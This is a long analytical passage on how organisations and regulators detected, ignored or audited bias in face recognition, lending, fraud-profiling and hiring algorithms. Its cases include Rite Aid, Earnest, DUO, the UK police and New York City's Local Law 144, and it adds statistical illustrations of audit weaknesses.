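*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of members of parliament, which they selected to cover a range of skin tones. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the products classified white men with 99% accuracy but misclassified as many as 35% of darker-skinned women.

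Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test on new versions of these products and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the original study had greatly reduced their errors on people other than white men. Amazon and Kairos still had much higher error rates, reaching 31% for darker-skinned women. Microsoft described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing.

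Public criticism may have pushed the named companies to act, which would explain this pattern. But, as noted in the commentary, the follow-up does not prove that the audit caused the improvement, partly because the researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos. If the error rate at one of them had fallen from 51% before the first audit to 31% afterwards, that company would have improved by 20 points without being named. A fair comparison needs measurements of both groups of companies before and after publication.

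The sample is also very small. If naming a company had no effect, and any two of the five were equally likely to have the highest error rates, the two unnamed companies would still have come out worst one time in ten. With only five companies, this test could not meet the usual 5% standard, even though both unnamed companies had higher error rates than all three named ones.

The named companies were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from Amazon and Kairos in their budgets, customers or existing plans. Both audits also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its product to do well on them without improving it as much for other people. In a stronger study, researchers would choose at random which companies to name, then retest every company, named or not, with new photographs.

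Even so, the follow-up showed that it was technically possible to reduce these errors substantially within about a year, which a company might otherwise have denied. Microsoft's account makes it likely that the audit contributed to at least one repair. The same claim is harder to make for pymetrics, because nobody has published a second round of results.

Access may matter as much as publicity. Researchers could test the face-analysis products by submitting photographs, whether or not the companies wanted them to. Outsiders can rarely test a hiring tool without buying it, and they cannot see its recommendations unless the vendor or an employer shares them. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union does for large online platforms. Without such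 a requirement, a vendor that withholds its data may look better than one that shares it, because nobody can count its results.

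## What investigations found inside organisations

Regulators can often demand a company's contracts, emails and policies, whereas researchers may be refused a vendor's data. Investigators can use these records to work out whether anyone tested for bias, who heard about a problem and who could have acted on it.

### Rite Aid's false alarms

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, announced a settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters.

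The FTC's court complaint (2023) described how the system worked. Staff added photographs of "persons of interest" to a watchlist, which grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The software compared customers' faces, captured by cameras, with the watchlist and gave each comparison a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, staff received an alert on their phones, generally without the score. Most watchlist entries included instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

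The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before using it. The company did not ask its original vendor for test results, and under the contract, the vendor took no responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When the company changed vendors, it again did not seek or receive evidence of accuracy.

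The original software had no way to record whether an alert was right. The replacement let staff mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, they recorded none for about two-thirds of alerts. For example, if staff record outcomes for 100 of 300 alerts and 40 of those are wrong, the share of wrong alerts among all 300 could be anywhere from 13% to 80%.

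Even so, staff recorded thousands of false alarms in those months. One photograph that a Bronx store added in May 2020 had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and it was always "Bad Match".

According to the FTC, Rite Aid also never checked whether the errors varied by race or sex, although it could have done a rough check with its own data. Alerts with low confidence scores, which were more likely to be wrong, were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were, and for watchlist entries with typically feminine names. This evidence is indirect, because customers do not always belong to the largest group in a store's area and a low score does not always mean a mistake, but it would have been a good reason to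 run a proper test.

Rite Aid's choice of stores also mattered. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. A store in those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have facial recognition. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, customers there would have faced more false alarms, and testing the software alone would not have revealed this.

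People at Rite Aid knew that the system made mistakes. An executive told a vendor that a photograph uploaded that day had caused "dozens of false alerts". The company investigated a case in which staff had called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture of "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and several customers complained of racial profiling. Rite Aid had these warnings but had not counted the errors or compared them between groups.

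Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023). VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reported that the company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended before the FTC began investigating. The pilot lasted eight years. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them.

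### What the order required of Rite Aid

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) also set conditions for any other system that analyses customers' biometric data for security, and for facial recognition after the ban. They amount to a fairly complete design for checks before and after release:

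- Rite Aid must make at least one qualified employee responsible for the programme.
- It must test each system before use and at least once a year afterwards, under realistic conditions. The tests must look for significant differences in error rates by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age and disability, alone or in combination.
- It must record whether each match or other output was wrong and what staff did in response.
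- It must review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any image linked to two or more wrong outputs.
- Its contracts must oblige vendors to supply the information it needs to assess the system.
- Its board must receive the written assessment every year.
- It must stop using a system if it lacks reliable scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate, or if it can't promptly remove a risk of substantial harm or discrimination.

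The duty to stop is the most important difference from the internal audit Raji and colleagues proposed, in which auditors only inform the decision. The testing requirement is less demanding than it looks, because Rite Aid must test for statistically significant differences but no sample size is specified. If the true error rates for two groups were 2% and 4%, Rite Aid would need about 1,130 volunteers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

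Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban expired, so its experience won't show how well these rules work for facial recognition.

### Earnest's missing certificates

In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which mainly makes and refinances student loans. Earnest used models to help decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The office alleged in the settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, that Earnest had failed to test these models for disparate impact.

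Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate, a US government figure for how often borrowers from a college default on their loans. According to the office, this input made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. For example, two applicants might both earn $60,000 and have always paid their bills, but one went to a college where 3% of borrowers default and the other to a college where 12% do. The second applicant would get a lower score because of other people's defaults. If Black applicants are more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates, they will lose more points on average, even though the model has no information about race.

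Earnest could have compared how many points each group lost on average because of this input. It would probably have had to estimate applicants' race, because US law generally stops lenders from asking for it on loans like these. The test would have been less precise but still possible.

Earnest's policy required that its compliance officer receive a certificate confirming that any new lending criterion complied with the company's fair-lending policy. The office alleged that no employee ever sent one. A missing certificate should be easy to notice, so perhaps the officer didn't look for them or lacked the authority to insist. Either way, Earnest had assigned someone to receive the results of a check but hadn't made sure that anyone did the check.

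Until 2018, underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications, could also overrule the models. They had no written policy on when to do so, and in internal messages they discussed individual colleagues' biases. The office alleged that Earnest then designed a model for new student loans at least partly to copy the earlier decisions. Copying them could have carried over any bias they contained.

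Rejected applicants had little chance of discovering any of this. Employees who turned down an application picked the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used. An applicant who had lost points for their college could therefore receive a letter that gave a different reason.

Earnest denied the allegations and any breach of the law, and said it had settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. The agreement requires it to stop using colleges' default rates and rankings, and to set up an oversight team whose chair is responsible for fair-lending tests. The tests must take place every year and after events that Earnest lists in advance, which may include a model update or a credible employee complaint. Staff must be able to report concerns about bias without repercussions. This might have helped the engineers in the interview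 studies who had grown tired of raising the subject, provided that the team had time to investigate.

### Eleven years of a Dutch risk profile

DUO, the Dutch government agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. Students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and inspectors checked whether they lived at the address they had given. The profile was a set of simple rules that assigned a higher risk to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents.

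None of these rules mentions ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background were more likely to fit the profile than students of Dutch or other European origin. Auditors later confirmed this disparity in data on more than 250,000 students. The profile had contributed to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

An agency that looks only at the cases it investigates can easily mistake such a profile for a successful one. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 students, and 5% of each group break the rules. If inspectors visit 2,000 students in group X and 500 in group Y, they will find about 100 offenders in group X and 25 in group Y. The agency might conclude that group X cheats four times as much, although about 5% of the students visited in each group had cheated. Checking a random sample of students would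 reveal the mistake, because the profile would not affect who was chosen.

DUO stopped using the profile after journalists reported in 2023 that students with a migration background were much more likely to be accused of fraud. A former student interviewed for Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) was disappointed that discrimination at such a large organisation was "not seriously looked into at all". In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government, which later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

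The problem of many hands doesn't explain this case well, because the same agency ran the profile, chose whom to inspect and held the results. It didn't need a vendor's permission to take a random sample or change a rule.

### A decision by Britain's police chiefs

Unlike DUO, Britain's police chiefs had test results in front of them when they restored the lower threshold on the national custody-photograph search. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, buys the algorithm, and police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Warnings about bias had begun about two years before the chiefs' decision:

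| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Home Office upgrades the algorithm |
| 2022 | Its tests find seven times as many correct matches, but more false positives for women than for men, and uneven performance across racial groups |
| Winter 2023 | It commissions independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and raise the threshold |
| October 2024 | The chiefs restore the old threshold, and ministers learn of the bias |
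| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the findings |

Wilding and Boffey reported the 2022 results. The dates when ministers learned of the bias and received the final report come from Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of the government's answers to Parliament.

A false positive occurs when the system wrongly suggests a match for someone who is not in the database. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives false positive rates at a lower threshold of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Wilding and Boffey reported that at certain settings the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. The Home Office and police chiefs refused to say which threshold the police were using, so outsiders could not tell which of these rates applied.

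The Home Office stressed that, at the setting the police used, the system found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. It said the bias appeared only in "a limited set of circumstances".

The police had reason to dislike the higher threshold. At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% would mean 3,500 searches returning a possible match instead of 14,000. But a possible match may be the offender or an innocent person, and the published figures do not separate the two. To judge the trade-off, the chiefs needed to know, for each group and threshold, how many possible matches led to a confirmed identification and how many led officers to the wrong person.

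The chiefs responded that restoring the threshold was not a decision they had taken lightly, according to DESIblitz. In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the chiefs cited the higher threshold's effect on "operational effectiveness". By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned because of a wrong match.

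The Home Office's main defence was that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that officers must always find other evidence before acting. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarised a Guardian article, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know they had to find other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Some users had also uploaded blurred pictures or pictures of several people. These findings weaken the argument that human checks made a biased algorithm safe, though they do not show that the bias led to arrests.

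The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In December 2025, the Home Office had said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias and would begin testing it early in 2026.

Both the data protection regulator and elected police commissioners objected. The regulator had learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In a statement from their association, the APCC, the commissioners complained of a "concerning in-built bias". They knew of no harm to any individual, but said the police had used the system without adequate safeguards.

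The regulator later audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the regulator wanted a senior person clearly in charge. In November 2026, the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Clearer oversight should help, but in 2024 the people in charge already knew about the bias. A watchdog would have made more difference then if the chiefs had needed its approval to lower the threshold.

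Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. It did so before the regulator's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Twitter's audit and its team

Twitter used an algorithm to crop large photographs to fit its timeline. In 2020, users posted examples in which the algorithm seemed to choose white faces over Black ones. The company replied that it had tested it before release without finding racial or gender bias, but agreed to look again.

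In 2021 Twitter's researchers reported that its automatic image-cropping algorithm departed slightly from equal treatment, by 4% in favour of white people over Black people and 8% in favour of women over men. The company largely stopped automatic cropping on its phone apps, and its researchers concluded that people should decide how to crop a picture. Twitter then offered prizes to outsiders who could find other biases in the algorithm.

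A test before release can miss an effect of this size if it uses too few pairs of faces. If a cropping tool chooses the white face in 54% of pairs, an auditor needs about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The users' examples could not show how often the tool favoured white faces, but they led the company to measure it.

Twitter had staff who could run the audit and leaders willing to remove a feature. Cropping was also easy to give up, because the company could show more of each picture instead. A pharmacy that turns off its cameras, or a police force that raises its threshold, may lose something it values more than Twitter valued cropping.

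Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the following month the company laid off nearly all the team that had worked on the audit. Musk defended the wider layoffs by saying Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The team had depended on support from the company's leaders, and its earlier success did not protect it when those leaders changed.

### Upstart's disagreement with its monitor

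The lender Upstart bases its decisions partly on applicants' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, worried that this could disadvantage communities of colour. In 2020, they and Upstart agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would investigate the lender's model as an independent monitor, as the firm describes in its *Featured Work*.

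The monitor, Relman Colfax, tested approval rates, prices, individual inputs and alternative models. One search for a fairer model, which it described in its third report, was already out of date because Upstart had updated its model. A search for alternatives to the updated version led to a disagreement that more testing could not settle, over whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory model that predicted defaults somewhat less accurately.

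Invented figures show why this is difficult. Suppose a lender's current model approves 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and 5.0% of its borrowers default. An alternative model approves 30% and 24% of the same groups, which raises the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.80, but 5.2% of its borrowers default. On 100,000 loans, that is 200 more defaults. If each costs $8,000, the lender loses an additional $1.6 million.

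A monitor could reply that the difference in default rates may not be real. If each rate came from a separate sample of 10,000 loans, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 percentage points. The lender could answer that it updates its model often, and that ten losses of 0.2 points would add up to 2 points. Both arguments are reasonable, so the lender and the monitor would need to agree on an acceptable loss before they saw the candidate models.

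In *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, the Student Borrower Protection Center called the work collaborative and said it had set a higher standard for testing. That seems fair, since Upstart agreed to publish a disagreement that most lenders would have kept private. But the monitor could only make recommendations, and the agreement, unlike the order against Rite Aid, let the company decide whether to keep using a model.

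### Ignorance, missing owners and deliberate choices

| Organisation | Bias checks | What its leaders knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | None before or after release, according to the FTC | That the system made many mistakes | Five-year ban and strict conditions |
| Earnest | None of its models, according to Massachusetts | Unclear | $2.5 million payment and annual tests |
| DUO | Audits after journalists' reports | Unclear before 2023 | Apology and repayments |
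| UK police | Tests in 2022 and from 2023 | The bias, by September 2024 | Threshold raised, then restored |
| Twitter | Before release and again after complaints | The measured bias | Cropping largely removed; team later cut |
| Upstart | Outside monitor while in use | The disparity and a possible alternative | No agreement on adopting it |

The explanation that an organisation did not know about the bias fits DUO and Earnest best, but both could have found out. The Massachusetts office alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair, which leaves open whether anyone there had noticed. Rite Aid's case is worse, because its staff kept reporting errors and the company still did not measure them. Under the incentive argument, some organisations would avoid testing to protect themselves from lawsuits. None of the documents shows that these organisations did so,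 but one with that motive would have good reason not to write it down.

In each case, somebody had enough authority to order a test, so missing ownership explains less than one might expect. Rite Aid's vendors disclaimed responsibility for mistakes, but Rite Aid helped set the threshold, ran the watchlist and told staff how to respond. Earnest had a compliance officer, and DUO controlled its own profile. But the job of testing regularly was either assigned to nobody or written down and not carried out.

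Among these cases, the British police are the clearest example of leaders knowingly accepting a bias. Police leaders had good measurements, a partial remedy and the power to use it, but they dropped the remedy because forces wanted more matches. More monitoring would not have prevented that decision, though earlier publication might have made it harder to defend.

Six cases can't show how common each kind of failure is, because investigators usually begin with a complaint. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 organisations never check for bias. If investigators report on half of those 100 and 1% of the other 900, they will publish 50 cases from organisations that never check and nine from organisations that do. About 85% of the published cases would involve an organisation that never checks, although only 10% of all organisations never check. Organisations that find a gap early and quietly repair it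 would hardly appear.

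## What happened when the law required audits

If organisations had to publish their bias audits, researchers could count the successes that would otherwise go unreported as well as the scandals. New York City tried this for hiring with Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

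### What Local Law 144 asks of employers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs in the city. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool and how to ask for a different process. It has to grant the request only if another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

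Auditors compare groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The 2020 audit of pymetrics had left out the combinations. If the tool selects who advances, auditors report selection rates and impact ratios. If it gives scores, they report each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample.

Using the median can hide a gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket chain, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. But the chain interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men. At that threshold the ratio is 6/14, or 0.43, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

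Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so no audit result counts as a fail. It also does not require an employer to repair or stop using a biased tool. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit or the notices. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied with this law, though it may have broken others.

Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool does this under the city's rules in three cases: its output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached in another way. A supermarket chain that ranks applicants mainly by the tool's score would therefore need an audit, while another chain using the same software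 would not if it said that its managers give more weight to interviews.

### Historical data and test data

An audit under the law is a check after release if it uses historical data, which come from employers' actual use of the tool. It is closer to a check before release if it uses test data, which are any other data. An auditor may use test data only if there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit.

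For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. Historical data was used in 75% of the reports and test data in 16%, and it was unclear which the other 9% used.

Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. If a program draws everyone's score from the same range, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

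Historical data have a different weakness, because the rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. As with pymetrics, pooled results can hide gaps at particular employers or in particular jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found identical results in reports from different employers, which they called "silent duplicates". Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed likely to share some underlying analyses. The rules may well allow this, but an applicant learns little about JetBlue from such a report.

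An annual audit may not use new data. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups appeared to cover the same period as the reports they replaced. An employer could therefore renew its audit without checking anything that had happened since the last one.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

To learn what a job applicant could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verification and a follow-up survey of the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

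These low numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or wants to hide a bad result. Of 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

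The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so it is weak evidence about shops and warehouses. The search also came only four months after the law took effect. But Gerchick and colleagues, who kept looking for another year, found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, and they suspected that employers were withholding bad results. Several auditors in a companion study supported this, reporting that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down its report before the students began searching, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. In *Code & conduct* (2024), Groves quotes an interviewee with experience at a vendor, who said that "everybody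 is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight" because it could prompt a lawsuit.

An employer might prefer to risk the fine because publishing the audit could cost more. As an invented example, suppose publishing a ratio of 0.7 raises the chance of losing a $2 million discrimination claim by 10 percentage points, an expected cost of $200,000. The largest fine for one violation that lasts a year is $547,500. If the employer sees a 5% chance of having to pay it, the expected fine is about $27,000. Withholding the audit remains cheaper until the chance of a full fine reaches about 37%.

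### Auditors between employers and vendors

For the companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think the law worked well.

Many of the auditors' difficulties arose because the law places the duty to audit on employers, while vendors often hold the data. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party and said they had to be aggressive to get the records. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers blocked their access.

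The two publications based on these interviews differ on why vendors escaped the duty. In *Code & conduct*, Groves attributes the change to lobbying while officials were drafting the rules. In their paper, Groves and colleagues say the main reason was the limited reach of a city government, since few vendors have their headquarters in New York. Both may have contributed. Interviewees who knew how officials had drafted the law also said lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools it covers.

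Even with access, auditors had much freedom in choosing data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules also allow an audit to leave out certain periods if it discloses this. A chain whose ratio for women moved between 0.7 and 0.9 over the year could therefore publish its best three months and disclose the dates, which few readers would know how to interpret.

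Some employers had no data on sex or race, and a few argued that this made bias impossible. Some auditors guessed people's groups from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One company assumed a 50/50 split between men and women because the national population is about evenly divided. If an auditor assumes that split among both the applicants and the people who advanced, the impact ratio will always be exactly 1.

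The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some only prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing problems, and some certified other people's audits. A few thought advising a client would compromise their independence, while others said working closely with clients led to better data and a better audit. In some early audits, another department of the employer did the work, on the grounds that it counted as independent.

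The law had some good effects. Auditors described clients who first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, but later accepted that their tool might be biased. One auditor said that the audit had given a client's staff a shared document about its AI system and the confidence to comment on how the company used it. These auditors have a reason to think well of audits because they sell them, but they criticised most other parts of the law, which makes their praise more believable.

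### What the published audits left out

Missing data were the most common problem Gerchick and colleagues found. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, this information was missing for more than half of applicants.

They calculated how low each ratio could be if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question and none had advanced. In this worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased, but a published ratio of 0.9 is much less reassuring if the true ratio could be 0.6.

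The published ratios were also less favourable than those in the earlier study. Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues counted nine such ratios out of 386, or 2.3%. Part of the difference arises because each audit reports many ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 38% of audits would contain at least one. The rest could come from the larger and later sample. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

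The rules allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. This mostly removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum share, because an audit of 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a useful test.

Other omissions made the audits hard to use. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62% they could not find the type of job. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing them. Employers also sometimes replaced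 an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

Companies still drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### One problem found by the city, 17 by the state

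The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective.

The department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. One company may account for several of the potential violations.

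The department chose the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It therefore reviewed employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help, but rejected applicants would still struggle to complain about a tool they may not know exists.

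Officials and researchers also disagree about whether the department can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no such power. The Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations itself but rarely did.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Without those steps, it has little basis for saying non-compliance is rare.

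The department got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, the agency that brought the case against Rite Aid. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, and describes algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's several priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions. The city council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026), but the study does not change who must carry out an audit.

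### How other laws divide the work

Laws elsewhere place duties on developers as well as deployers, or make bias unlawful without requiring an audit:

| Law | Developer or vendor | Deployer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No duty to audit | Independent audit every year, with a published summary | July 2023 |
| California, employment rules | May be liable as the employer's agent | Must not discriminate; must keep records for four years | October 2025 |
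| Illinois, Human Rights Act | No separate duty to test | Must give notice and must not discriminate | January 2026 |
| Colorado, AI law as passed in 2024 | Must take reasonable care, inform deployers and report discrimination | Must take reasonable care, assess impact and review each system every year | Originally February 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act | Must monitor high-risk systems after sale | Must monitor use and tell the provider about risks | Originally August 2026 |

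New York City's law and the California and Illinois rules are in force. Colorado's governor signed the state's law with reservations and asked for changes, and the legislature later postponed it to June 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's duties for systems such as hiring tools until as late as December 2027. Companies in either place need to check the current text before relying on the original.

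The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring monitoring. It treats hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk. The provider, the Act's term for the developer, must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's life. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell the provider if it finds a serious risk. In the supermarket example, the vendor would still have work to do after the sale, and the chain would have to send it information.

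This arrangement deals with the separation Widder and Nafus described, where engineers could not find out what customers did with their work. But the Act does not set a maximum gap between groups or require an outside auditor for hiring tools. A provider could monitor accuracy carefully and pay little attention to selection rates, as Google's engineering checklist allowed.

Colorado's 2024 law was more specific about discrimination. Deployers would have to assess the impact of each high-risk system every year and within 90 days of a substantial change, and check every year whether it was causing discrimination. A developer or deployer that discovered discrimination would have to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days. This reporting duty might encourage companies to fix their systems, but it also gives them another reason not to look for discrimination. To offset this, the law presumed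 that companies which followed its requirements had taken reasonable care.

California's employment rules make bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim, though they don't require an audit. How recent and thorough the testing was matters, as does how the employer responded to the results. An employer that recently tested its tool and fixed a gap is in a better position than one that never tested. This gives employers less reason to avoid testing, although one that finds a gap and doesn't fix it may be in the worst position. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an increasingly complex set of requirements for employers in the state.

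Since January 2026, Illinois law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Employers have to decide for themselves how to find out whether their tools discriminate.

### Suing the vendor

American courts may impose a duty on vendors that New York City's law did not. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

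Workday argued that it was not the employer and did not make the decisions. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, a vendor may be liable when employers hand over traditional hiring work, such as rejecting applicants, to its software. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had said in court filings that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

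Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and neither ruling found that they do. At these early stages, the judge mainly had to decide whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. But the agency theory matters for monitoring because a vendor can compare results across all its customers and change the model for all of them. A vendor that expects to answer for the outcomes has a reason to do both. The threat of liability may also lead it to write contracts that shift responsibility back to employers, or to stop collecting data that could be used against it.

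### Less pressure from Washington

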